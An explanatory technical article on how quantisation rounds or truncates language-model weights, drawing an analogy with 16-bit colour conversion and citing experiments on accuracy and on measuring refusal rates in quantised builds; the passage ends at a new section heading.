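# Truncation bias, rounding error and the safety behaviour of quantised language models

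## What is quantised in a language model, and what counts as its safety behaviour?

Quantisation is the practice of storing a model's numbers on a coarse grid of values so that each number takes fewer bits. A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, and developers usually release that list at 16 bits per number. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, point out that GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, fills 350 GB at that precision, while NVIDIA's B200 processor has 192 GB of memory. People who want to run a model on a laptop or a phone therefore convert it to 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. Four bits shrink the file to roughly a quarter at little cost in ability. Whether the copy still refuses the same requests is something that users mostly take on trust, according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

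Quantisation slightly changes almost every number it converts. When software cuts 24-bit colour to 16 bits by dropping the low bits, it shifts colours in a predictable direction. Do a language model's refusals shift as predictably when it is quantised?

### Weights, activations and the key-value cache

A weight is a number set during training and stored in the model file. An activation is a number the model computes while processing text. The key-value cache holds activations from earlier in the text so that the model need not recompute them for each new token (a word or piece of a word). Jokar (2026) counts seven weight matrices in an ordinary layer of a current model in the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization*. Each matrix multiplies incoming activations, and together the seven hold nearly all of the layer's parameters.

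Post-training quantisation is applied to a model that has already been trained. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe it as a push-button method that needs little or no data, unlike quantisation-aware training, which retrains the model with simulated rounding. A conversion program rounds every weight to the grid once and saves the results in a new file, so the weight error is the same for every user and every prompt. Activations do not exist until a prompt arrives, so the program that runs the model has to round them as it runs, and their error changes with the text. The same program rounds each cache entry once, when it stores it, and uses the rounded entry for every later token.

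Engineers abbreviate these choices. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, W4A4 means 4 bits for both, and a suffix such as KV4 means the cache is also stored at 4 bits. Weight-only quantisation suits a single user, because producing each token requires reading all the weights from memory, which takes most of the time. With long texts or many simultaneous users, the cache can take up more memory than the weights.

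### The grid, the step and the shared scale

The plainest grid has evenly spaced values, and the step is the distance between two neighbours. For each weight *w* the program stores only a small whole number, the code, and it recovers an approximate weight by multiplication:

code = round(*w* / *s*),  stored value = *s* × code

*s* is the scale, which on an evenly spaced grid equals the step. Storing a separate scale for every weight would save no memory, so neighbouring weights share one, commonly in groups of 32, 64 or 128. The scale is usually set so that the group's largest weight in absolute value just fits on the grid. Four bits allow sixteen codes, of which a symmetric grid uses the fifteen from −7 to 7. If the largest absolute value in a group is 0.7, the step is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1.

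Under that rule, a single large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group. If a weight of 2.8 is added to the same group, the step becomes 0.4 and a weight of −0.12 rounds to zero. The program can instead use clipping, which means choosing a smaller step and replacing any value beyond the end of the grid with the last grid value. Nagel and colleagues treat the choice of step as a trade-off, since a larger step reduces clipping but increases rounding error.

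### Truncation and rounding to nearest

Truncation drops the low bits of a value. This moves the value down (floor) or toward zero, depending on how the machine encodes negative numbers. Rounding to nearest moves a value to the closest grid value, above or below. The rounding error is the stored value minus the original value, and it is biased if its average is not zero.

Suppose that the original values spread evenly between grid points. Under floor, a value that lies a distance *u* above the grid point below it moves down by *u*, with *u* anywhere from 0 to *s*. The error is −*u* and its mean is −*s*/2. Under rounding to nearest the error lies anywhere from −*s*/2 to *s*/2, with mean zero. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the same for both, because in each case the errors fill an interval of width *s* evenly:

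variance = (1/*s*) ∫ *x*² d*x* from −*s*/2 to *s*/2 = *s*²/12

Floor and rounding to nearest produce errors with the same variance, *s*²/12, but floor also shifts values down by *s*/2 on average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean, so it is *s*²/12 for rounding to nearest and *s*²/12 + *s*²/4 = *s*²/3 for floor, four times as much.

Four weights on a grid with step 0.1 make this concrete.

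| Weight | Nearest | Error | Floor | Error | Toward zero | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.4 | +0.03 | 0.3 | −0.07 | 0.3 | −0.07 |
| −0.12 | −0.1 | +0.02 | −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| 0.26 | 0.3 | +0.04 | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| −0.47 | −0.5 | −0.03 | −0.5 | −0.03 | −0.4 | +0.07 |
| Sum | | +0.06 | | −0.24 | | −0.04 |

The +0.06 under rounding to nearest is due to chance, since four unbiased errors of this size typically sum to about 0.06 in either direction. The −0.24 under floor is close to the −0.20 that the formula predicts. Over 4,096 weights, floor accumulates an error of about −205, while rounding to nearest accumulates about 1.8 in either direction.

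Truncation toward zero shrinks all four magnitudes, reducing their total from 1.22 to 1.00, even though its errors have the sum closest to zero. It never increases a weight's magnitude, and leaves it unchanged only if the weight is already on the grid. Positive weights err downward and negative weights upward, so in a group balanced around zero the errors cancel, and averaging them all won't reveal this bias.

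Jokar notes that the assumption of an even spread is a good approximation at four bits and becomes exact only as the step size approaches zero.

### Formats and methods

A quantisation format specifies the grid and the layout of the scales. The table lists the common formats, and its figures for bits per weight include the scales.

| Format | Grid | Weights per scale | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
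| 8-bit integer | evenly spaced | 64 | 8.5 |
| 4-bit integer | evenly spaced | 64 | 4.5 |
| NF4 | 16 levels, densest near zero | 64 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6 | 32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | same as MXFP4 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Q4_K_M (GGUF) | mostly 4-bit, evenly spaced | 32, in blocks of 256 | about 5.0 |

A build is one quantised copy of a model, made by one method and one program. The integer rows describe the builds that Kaya made with mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers. Eight-bit codes produce much smaller rounding errors than four-bit codes. With codes up to 127, the group whose largest weight is 0.7 gets a step of about 0.0055, which is about one-eighteenth of the four-bit step.

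*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4). Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, and NF4 places its sixteen levels so that each should receive about the same number of weights. The lower figure in the table applies when the program also quantises the scales.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 store each value as a 4-bit floating-point number, with gaps between representable values that widen away from zero. In MXFP4, blocks of 32 values share one scale, which must be a power of two (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*). NVFP4, NVIDIA's variant, uses blocks of 16 values. Each block has an 8-bit scale that can take values between the powers of two, and the whole matrix has a further scale (NVIDIA, 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*). Each NVFP4 block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5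 bits per value (*SharQ*, 2026).

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), an evaluation of its quantisation options, distinguishes older types such as Q4_0 and Q8_0 from the newer K-quants, which group weights into blocks of 256, each divided into smaller sub-blocks. The digit in each type's name gives the nominal number of bits. None of these types quantises activations, according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026).

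GPTQ and AWQ are methods for choosing which grid value each weight receives, not formats. The baseline for both is rounding each weight separately to the nearest grid value. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) first runs sample text through the model and records the inputs to each layer. It then rounds each layer's weights column by column. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on the sample text as close as possible to the original output. These adjustments have often changed a weight by the time it is rounded. GPTQ rounds the adjusted weight to the nearest grid value, which may not be the one nearest to the original weight.

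AWQ keeps the same rounding rule but rescales some weights before rounding. Lin and colleagues found that 1% or less of the weights matter far more than the rest, and that these are the weights multiplied by large activations. AWQ multiplies these weights by a factor greater than one and divides the matching activations by the same factor, which would leave the layer's output unchanged if nothing were rounded. The largest weight in the group usually stays the same, so the rounding step does too, and the error on the enlarged weights is smaller relative to their size.

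### Measuring refusals and compliance

People who convert models check them, and the llama.cpp documentation names two customary measures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a reference text, and Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far its predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's. Neither counts refusals, so testers who want to count them need prompts and a way of labelling the replies.

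The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. AdvBench, a list of 520 blunt harmful instructions, is a common source of these requests. Jailbreak prompts are a harder test because they wrap a harmful request in a story, a role or some other device meant to get it past the model's training. For these prompts, testers usually report a compliance rate, the share of test requests that the model fulfils. Studies that count harmful successes call it the attack success rate. Refusal and compliance rates do not always add up to 100%, because a reply can also be incoherent. Kaya's labelling scheme has a separate class for incoherent replies.

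A model could score perfectly on all of these measures by refusing everything. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. One test set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Without this check, a model that merely refuses more often after quantisation would look safer. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made a model more likely to refuse.

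Tests of this kind produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read. A keyword detector, which searches for phrases such as "I cannot", takes little compute to run. It is now more common to use a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and assigns a label. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), for example, used WildGuard, a judge with 7 billion parameters, to label each reply as refused or complied.

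Both instruments make mistakes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared them with human labels. Its first keyword detector found only a third of the refusals, partly because one family of models wrote refusals with a curly apostrophe that the keyword list lacked. The sample deliberately included known failures like this, but outside them the detector still found only 60%. WildGuard found 95%. Two strong judges can also agree well with each other. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) had a second model relabel 11,470 items, and it gave the same answer on 89.9%. But agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In one of Kaya's tests, the judge counted 21.1% of replies as harmful where the human labels implied 38.3%, largely because many replies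 hit the length limit just as they began to comply.

How much an instrument's errors matter depends on whether their rates stay constant. Abbas and colleagues show that if the error rates are the same before and after quantisation, the errors can shrink a real change but cannot create or reverse one. Suppose a judge catches 80% of refusals and wrongly reports a refusal in 10% of other replies. A true drop of 10 points then appears as 7. Now suppose the true refusal rate stays at 90%, but quantisation alters the model's phrasing so that the judge catches only 70% of refusals. The measured rate falls by 9 points even though the model refuses as often as before.

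Individual replies are unstable even with a perfect judge. Kaya compared Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model from Alibaba, with its 8-bit build, starting each reply with a few words of compliance. The build predicted reference text as well as the original did, yet only 8% of its replies matched the original's token for token, and the judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts. The rate of harmful replies changed by only 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Churn is the share of prompts whose outcome changes in either direction. Shift, which unlike churn can be positive or negative, is the change in the rate itself, in percentage points, between the original model and a build on the same prompts.

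### Two separate questions

Quantisation could bias both the numbers in a model and its behaviour. Bias in the numbers is a matter of arithmetic, and depends on whether the software truncates or rounds to nearest and on how the format handles values at the ends of its grid. Its effect on behaviour has to be tested by experiment. A biased error might fall on weights that have little to do with refusing and leave the refusal rate unchanged. An error that averages to zero over billions of weights is still a fixed set of small changes within any one build, and could consistently raise or lower that model's refusal rate.

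Kaya's results show that the two can diverge. The default 4-bit builds all use rounding to nearest. When given the opening of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original. When given jailbreak prompts and left to begin its own replies, the 4-bit build of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often than the original.

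## Why does 16-bit colour shift colours in a direction that can be calculated?

A 24-bit colour stores red, green and blue as 8-bit whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual 16-bit format, called RGB565 or 5-6-5, keeps 5 bits for red, 6 for green and 5 for blue. Green gets the extra bit because the eye is most sensitive to it. Red and blue each lose their three lowest bits, which leaves 32 levels spaced 8 apart on the original scale. Green loses its two lowest bits, which leaves 64 levels spaced 4 apart.

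Much of the software and hardware that makes this conversion truncates the values. The code in the Linux kernel's *drm_format_internal.h* masks out the low bits and shifts the rest into place without rounding. Microchip's *RGB Mode* describes a circuit that discards the same bits when sending colours to a small screen. Truncation can only lower a value. The colour the viewer sees also depends on how a screen or program later expands the 5 or 6 bits back to the full range.

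### Filling the gap with zeros

The simplest way to get back to 8 bits is to put zeros where the lost bits were. White is 255 in all three channels, or #FFFFFF in the hexadecimal notation of web pages. Truncation reduces it to 31, 63 and 31, and zero filling turns these into 248, 252 and 248, or #F8FCF8. MicroEJ's *From Design Tool to 16-Bit Display*, a training page for developers of small devices, uses this example.

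Under zero filling, each channel loses the value of its dropped bits. Red and blue each drop three bits, worth 0 to 7, so they lose 3.5 levels on average if all values are equally common. Green drops two bits, worth 0 to 3, and loses 1.5 on average. These losses are slightly less than half a step (4 and 2) because the original values are whole numbers, so the loss never reaches a full step. Colours therefore become darker on average, and relatively greener because green loses two levels less than red and blue.

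The shift can be calculated exactly for greys. A grey has the same value in all three channels. Every channel drops the lowest two bits, and red and blue also drop the third, which is worth 4. That bit is 1 in half of the 256 greys, and these turn slightly green because red and blue end up 4 levels below green. The other half stay neutral, and none turn purple. Android's developer documentation page *Bitmap.Config* warns of a "greenish tint" in this format. It doesn't give the cause, but zero filling produces the same tint.

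### Copying the high bits

W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, the standard for PNG image files, generally advises against zero filling because it cannot reproduce white and darkens the image slightly. A better method is bit replication, which copies the highest bits into the empty low positions. In the standard's example, repeating the first three bits of the 5-bit value 27 (11011 in binary) gives 222 (11011110). This method reproduces white as 255, since 11111 becomes 11111111.

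Bit replication approximates multiplying by 255/31 and rounding, which is the method in Apple's *vImageConvert_RGB565toRGB888(_:_:_:)*. *Fast Unorm Conversions* (rundevelopment, 2024) prints a table of all 32 exact results, and bit replication differs from it at only four levels, by one each time.

The error in red or blue is now easy to write down. Truncation takes away the bottom three bits of the original value, and replication adds its top three bits in their place:

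error = (top three bits) − (bottom three bits)

Both terms range from 0 to 7 and average 3.5, so the mean error over all 256 levels is zero and the conversion is unbiased by the usual definition. The same is true for green, where the terms have two bits instead of three and average 1.5.

Bit replication still shifts colours in a direction that can be calculated. In the darkest 32 levels, the top three bits are all 0, so replication adds nothing back and the mean error in red is −3.5. In the brightest 32 they are all 1, so replication adds back 7 and the mean error is +3.5. The mean error rises by one level with each band of 32. A night scene would therefore come out darker and a snow scene brighter, even though the errors cancel when averaged over the whole range.

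Bit replication tints some greys purple and others green. Grey 128 is 10000000 in binary. Red and blue keep the first five bits, 10000, which expand to 10000100, or 132. Green keeps the first six, 100000, which expand to 10000010, or 130. The result, (132, 130, 132), is slightly purple. Grey 100 is 01100100, and the same steps give (99, 101, 99), which is slightly green. Zero filling would leave grey 128 unchanged and turn grey 100 into (96, 100, 96). Of all 256 greys, 112 turn purple under bit replication, 112 turn green and 32 stay neutral. No tint exceeds four levels. The strongest green tints occur among the dark greys and the strongest purple tints among the bright ones.

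### A pale purple grey in GNOME

Pedersen (2002) described one such tint in *gdk_rgb_xpixel_from_rgb_internal() ignores low order bits*, a bug report for GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux. A grey appeared as pale purple on a 5-6-5 screen. The GNOME function took 16 bits per channel, with values from 0 to 65,535, and the grey had a value of 63,568 in each channel, or 97.0% of full intensity.

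In binary this number begins 111110. Red and blue kept the first five bits, 11111, which is 31 out of 31, or 100%. Green kept all six, which make 62 out of 63, or 98.4%. On the 8-bit scale the original grey was about 247, and the screen showed roughly (255, 251, 255). All three channels became brighter, even though the function only discards bits. The expansion caused the increase, because the screen displays 31 as full intensity. If the expansion had filled the missing low bits with zeros, the codes 31 and 62 would have represented the same value and the grey would have stayed neutral.

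Rounding to nearest would have fixed this colour. Since 97.0% of 31 is 30.07 and 97.0% of 63 is 61.1, the codes would have been 30 and 61, which both expand to 247. Pedersen attached a similar patch. Owen Taylor, who answered the report, objected that half of all pure greys inevitably become non-grey in this format, and that a different rule only changes which ones. Half is the proportion for zero filling, and the count above shows that it is higher on a screen that treats 31 as full intensity, but his objection stands. Rounding to nearest turns grey 128 into (132, 130, 132) and grey 100 into (99, 101, 99), just as truncation with bit replication does.

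Pedersen accepted the point about greys and suggested instead converting all three channels at 5 bits when the input is grey. Taylor preferred to do what other software did, and thought a couple of floating-point operations per pixel would be too slow for related code. He added that people who cared tended to pick colours that the standard conversion preserved. The tracker lists the bug as "WONTFIX".

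### What rounding and dithering repair

Rounding to nearest takes little more work than truncation. The program scales the value to the new range, adds 0.5 and drops the fraction. Microsoft's *Data type conversion* specifies this method for converting fractional colour values to whole numbers in Direct3D, the Windows graphics interface. The PNG standard describes the same formula as the most accurate, but a plain shift as good enough for many displays.

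The following figures for red and blue, calculated over all 256 levels, show what each choice does.

| Conversion | Mean error, all levels | Mean error, darkest 32 | Mean error, brightest 32 | Largest error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate, fill with zeros | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Truncate, copy high bits | 0 | −3.5 | +3.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Round to nearest, expand by exact scaling | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 4 | 5.8 |

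Rounding nearly removes the bias at both ends of the range, which bit replication cannot do, but it does not reduce banding. In a smooth gradient, such as a clear sky, all values that round to the same level become identical, and the eye sees a flat stripe with an edge. MicroEJ explains that banding is worst in a gradient between two close colours, because it crosses few steps and produces few, wide bands. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually differ by more than a step already, so the detail hides the bands.

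Dithering breaks up the bands by adding noise before rounding. Wronski (2016), in *Dithering part one*, demonstrates it on a constant signal of 0.3 that has to become 0 or 1. Plain rounding gives 0 every time, so the signal is always 0.3 too low. If one first adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, the result is 1 whenever that number exceeds 0.2, which happens 30% of the time. The average is then right. In Wronski's run the mean error fell to 0.013, while the largest single error grew from 0.3 to 0.7. (Applied to a model's weights, the same trick goes by the name of stochastic rounding.)

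Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy (1992), in *Quantization and Dither*, a survey of the theory for digital audio, show that evenly spread noise exactly one step wide makes the mean error zero for any input, not just 0.3. The variance of the error still depends on the input. A value on the grid passes through without error, while one halfway between two grid points gets the most noise. In pictures this leaves faint bands of clean pixels. Wronski (2016), in *Dithering part three*, removes them with triangular noise, which is the sum of two independent noises of the first kind. This makes the variance the same for every input, at *s*²/4, three times the *s*²/12 of ordinary rounding.

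Dithering does not restore lost bits. MicroEJ counted the colours in one gradient and found 170 at full depth, 23 after truncation and 45 after dithering. The dithered version used the same levels of red and blue as the truncated one. Its extra colours came from neighbouring pixels alternating between levels, and the eye averages those pixels into a gradient.

The eye averages the light from dithered pixels, which is not proportional to their stored values. According to Project Nayuki's *Gamma-aware image dithering*, a stored value of 127.5 gives only about 22% of the light of 255 on a typical screen. An even mix of black and white pixels has the same average stored value but gives off 50% of the light, more than twice as much as it should. The project's demonstration, at 2 bits per channel, is visibly too bright. The effect is small with the much finer steps of 5-6-5, but errors that average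 to zero in the file can still change the average brightness on the screen.

### What makes the shift predictable

Colour values are never negative, so truncating one toward zero is the same as taking its floor. This makes the value smaller, which darkens the pixel.

The conversion also handles each channel separately, by one known rule with a fixed step. The new red value depends only on the old red value, so one table of 256 entries for red and blue and another for green describe the conversion of any picture. The rule has to include the expansion, because the same truncated codes can make a grey neutral or purple depending on how they are expanded. With bit replication, predicting whether a picture will darken also requires knowing roughly how bright it is. Pedersen's special case for greys would have complicated this, because the program would have had to read all three channels before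 converting any of them.

Finally, the output is the colour itself. No later step combines one pixel's error with those of thousands of others, or compares a total with a threshold to decide what to show. The screen applies a brightness curve, but that curve always rises, so a lower stored value always gives less light.

These are the conditions to test in a language model. Its weights can be positive or negative, and lowering a negative weight increases its magnitude, so the first test is whether the software moves the values, or their magnitudes, mostly one way. The second is whether it applies one fixed rule to each weight, regardless of the neighbouring weights. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the model computes a refusal from billions of stored numbers.

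## Do language model quantisers truncate, and what happens when weights are truncated?

Ordinary conversion programs round each weight to the nearest grid value, sometimes after adjusting it, rather than truncating it. Truncation is used in a newer type of file that can be read at several bit widths, but the program adds a constant to cancel the average shift that truncation causes. Without that constant, the language models tested in 2026 scored zero on maths problems.

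### How common quantisers choose the stored value

Plain 8-bit and 4-bit integer quantisation rounds to the nearest value, as in the white paper by Nagel and colleagues. The first methods for very large models, named by Frantar and colleagues as ZeroQuant, LLM.int8() and nuQmm, did the same because more complex methods would have taken too long at that scale.

NF4 has unevenly spaced levels but also rounds each weight to the nearest one. In the formula given in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* (2023), the quantiser divides each weight *w* in a block by *M*, the block's largest absolute value, and chooses the level *q* that minimises |*q* − *w*/*M*|. *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes the same steps in bitsandbytes, a widely used library for NF4.

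In ggml, the library underneath llama.cpp, a function called best_index_int8 finds the two levels on either side of a value and returns the closer one. A value halfway between them goes to the upper level, but few weights land exactly there. Other routines in the same file round with a helper called nearest_int.

AWQ also rounds to nearest, after enlarging the most important weights. When Lin and colleagues doubled the most important 1% of weights in Meta's older OPT-6.7B model, the step stayed the same in about 92% of groups. The relative error on the doubled weights fell by nearly half, and perplexity at 3 bits fell from 23.5 to 11.9. Rescaling doesn't push the errors to one side, and neither do the rotations that Jokar surveys, which many 4-bit research methods apply before rounding.

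GPTQ also rounds each weight to the nearest grid point, but it may first adjust the weight to compensate for earlier rounding errors. Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal, both have a weight of 0.34, and the grid has a step of 0.1. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.3 and 0.3, so their sum is 0.08 too low. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.38 and rounds to 0.4. The sum is now only 0.02 too high. The size of the correction depends on how strongly the inputs vary together in the sample text.

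The second weight went up only because the first had gone down. GPTQ can therefore give two weights of 0.34 different values, so it can't be described by a table that lists one new value for each old one, as a colour conversion can. Even under plain rounding, a weight's error depends on the largest weight in its group, because that weight sets the step size.

### Files that do truncate

A nested file stores each weight at, say, 8 bits, and the program reads only the top 4, 3 or 2 bits when it needs to save time or memory. Cutting 24-bit colour to 16 bits is the same operation. The codes are non-negative integers, so dropping their low bits rounds them down.

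Matryoshka Quantization, a nested method from 2025, avoids plain truncation by reading one extra bit to decide whether to round up. The extra bit costs speed. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MatMoE*, point out that a 2-bit model then has to fetch 3 bits per weight, which cuts its theoretical speed-up over 4 bits from 2 times to 1.33 times. They drop the low bits instead and add back what truncation removes on average. If the program drops *d* bits, the lost part ranges from 0 to 2^*d* − 1, and its average is

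*C* = (2^*d* − 1) / 2

Truncating two bits loses 1.5 levels on average, and truncating three loses 3.5. A colour converter that fills the gap with zeros has the same average losses, 1.5 in green and 3.5 in red and blue. *MatGPTQ* (Kleinegger, Crnčević and Alistarh, 2026) uses the same constant and merges it into an offset that the format already stores, so it takes no extra memory. *TruncQuant* (2025) instead trains the network on a grid that already matches the truncated values.

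No single constant can replace a dropped bit in floating-point formats such as MXFP4. Kleinegger and colleagues explain that dropping a bit in these formats changes the value by an amount that depends on the rest of the number. These formats also store the sign separately, so dropping low bits moves a value toward zero rather than down.

### What floor does to a layer's output

Each output of a layer is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, so its error is the sum of the rounding errors multiplied by the same inputs. Take 4,096 inputs with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, and measure the errors in steps. Floor lowers each weight by half a step on average, so it shifts the output by

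−0.5 × 4,096 × 0.1 ≈ −205 steps

Rounding to nearest produces no average shift. If the errors are independent, each term has variance (1² + 0.1²)/12, and the standard deviation of the sum is

√(4,096 × 1.01 / 12) ≈ 19 steps

Floor has a root-mean-square error of 0.58 steps per weight, twice the 0.29 steps of rounding to nearest. In the output, its error is about eleven times as large, because one-sided errors grow in proportion to the number of inputs, while symmetric errors mostly cancel and grow with the square root of that number. With 64 inputs, the one-sided and symmetric errors would be similar, at 3.2 and 2.3 steps.

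A shift of 205 steps is larger than the normal variation between the layer's outputs, which have a standard deviation of roughly 170 steps. Noise of 19 steps is small by comparison. The estimate of 170 assumes that the weights follow a bell curve, in which case the largest of 64 weights is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from zero. On a 4-bit grid that fits this largest weight, one standard deviation of the weights is about 2.7 steps.

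Rounding weights down also shifts all of a layer's outputs in the same direction, because the average shift is minus half a step times the sum of the inputs, and every output shares those inputs. The direction depends on the text being processed, and if the inputs sum to a negative number, lowering the weights raises the outputs. Even if the inputs average zero over many tokens, each token's outputs would still share a shift of about 32 steps, up for some tokens and down for others.

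Truncation toward zero shrinks the outputs by about 15% under the same assumptions. It doesn't cause the shared shift that floor does, because its errors on positive and negative weights cancel. Many models rescale their activations between layers, which would partly undo a uniform shrinkage, so truncation toward zero would probably do less damage than floor.

### Experiments with one-sided rounding

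*Up or Down?* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2020) tested one-sided rounding on ResNet18, an image classifier. They quantised only its first layer, to 4 bits, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, where the classifier chooses among 1,000 categories. Ceiling always rounds a value up, while stochastic rounding chooses up or down at random, with the closer grid value more likely.

| Rounding of the first layer | Accuracy |
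|---|---|
| To nearest | 52.29% |
| Floor | 0.10% |
| Ceiling | 0.10% |
| Stochastic, mean of 100 runs | 52.06% (standard deviation 5.52) |
| Stochastic, best of 100 runs | 63.06% |

An accuracy of 0.10% is no better than guessing. Always rounding down and always rounding up do equal damage, so the harm comes from the errors all having the same sign, whether positive or negative.

Language models fail just as completely when their weights are truncated. Wei and colleagues cut the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, from 4 bits to 2. They tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on two programming tests.

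| Cut from 4 bits to 2 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding with an extra bit | 21.9% | 14.6% | 17.0% |
| Floor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Floor plus 1.5 | 24.5% | 15.2% | 15.8% |

Oberländer, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *GRINQH*, got the same result with nested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. Without a correction, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100 million, compared with about 9 to 26 for the original models. They attribute the collapse to bias that accumulates from layer to layer. Their correction adds a fixed amount to each truncated weight without changing the stored bits, so it removes the average error but recovers none of the lost detail. With this correction, Llama-3.1-8B solved 81.5% of the problems while reading about 3 bits per weight, compared with 85.1% for the original.

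Removing the average error does not always make truncation as accurate as rounding. The method in *GRINQH* reads more bits for weights that multiply large activations, and with this method corrected truncation came within 0.6 points of rounding in average accuracy on all seven models. When every weight got the same number of bits, truncation did much worse than rounding. Kleinegger and colleagues largely avoided this loss by taking the shortened versions into account when choosing the 8-bit codes. At 3 bits, their Llama-3.1-8B solved 68.3% of GSM8K, compared with 69.9% for a model that GPTQ had converted directly to 3 bits.

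None of these experiments counted refusals, but a model with a perplexity above 100 million would probably produce incoherent text. Taking the floor of a model's weights at these bit widths destroys the behaviour that a refusal test would measure, whereas truncating a picture only darkens it slightly.

### Errors of similar size with different effects

The stochastic runs in the 2020 experiment show that symmetric errors can differ in their effect on accuracy. All 100 runs used the same grid and an unbiased rule, but their accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The network was more accurate in 48 of them than with rounding to nearest, even though rounding to nearest minimises the error on every weight.

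Nagel and colleagues use an example with two weights to show why rounding to nearest is not always best. The weights' errors, Δ₁ and Δ₂, increase the network's loss in proportion to Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₁Δ₂. If both errors are half a step, this sum is 0.75 when they have the same sign and 0.25 when they have opposite signs. Rounding to nearest treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the last term. Their method, AdaRound, learns whether to round each weight up or down so that the layer's output changes as little as possible.

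Later work applied learned rounding to language models. *Optimize Weight Rounding via Signed Gradient Descent for the Quantization of LLMs* (2023) presents AutoRound, and *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* (2026) presents another method, which usually lowers perplexity further when combined with GPTQ.

The differences between quantisation methods can be very large at low precision. Oberländer and colleagues compared 3-bit builds of Qwen3-8B, all with 128 weights per scale. The original model solved 88.3% of GSM8K problems. The build that used rounding to nearest solved 15.5%, while the GPTQ and AutoRound builds each solved 67.8%. An average error near zero is therefore weak evidence of how well a build works, because the result also depends on which weights were rounded up and which were rounded down.

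### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding, the counterpart of dithering, gives each weight an expected error of zero. *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding* (2024) traces the method to work by von Neumann and Goldstine in 1947. Rounding to nearest produces errors that average zero only across many weights, so *QuIP* (2023), a paper on 2-bit quantisation, calls it "biased".

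Stochastic rounding removes the bias from each weight but makes the errors larger. If a weight is a fraction *u* of a step *s* above the next lower grid value, its rounding error has variance *u*(1 − *u*)*s*². Averaged over *u* from 0 to 1, this is *s*²/6, twice the mean squared error of rounding to nearest.

Stochastic rounding is a poor choice for stored weights. The conversion program makes each random choice once and saves the result, so every user gets the same rounding errors and later runs can't average them out. *QuIP* compared stochastic rounding with rounding to nearest within GPTQ, on OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. At 4 bits, stochastic rounding gave worse perplexity at every size, by 27.8 in the smallest model and 0.9 in the largest. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that stochastic rounding also did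 worse for 4-bit activations, on every model and in every repetition.

The best rounding rule can also differ between parts of one model. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) reduced the precision of six layers inside the feedforward blocks of DistilGPT-2, a small language model. Perplexity rose by 6% with stochastic rounding and by 27% with rounding to nearest. At the output layer, which scores every possible next token, rounding to nearest was better. An error that raises all the scores equally does no harm, because only the differences between them matter, but stochastic rounding changes each score by a different amount.

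Stochastic rounding is most useful where a program rounds the same quantity repeatedly. Rounding to nearest discards a change smaller than half a step each time, whereas stochastic rounding preserves it on average. Training involves many such small changes. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) reports on a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained using 4-bit arithmetic in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. The model's perplexity was 10.02 without stochastic rounding and 9.90 with it, level with the 9.92 from 16-bit training.

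Some newer models also keep a running state that they update with every token. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) stored this state at 8 bits and tested three models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen-3.5 scored 54.0% with rounding to nearest and 79.5% with stochastic rounding, compared with 82.3% with an unquantised state. The other two models also did better with stochastic rounding, by 6.5 and 8.1 points. This is probably because errors in the state carry over from one token to the next, so even a small bias can accumulate over thousands of tokens.

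## Which errors still lean one way after rounding to nearest?

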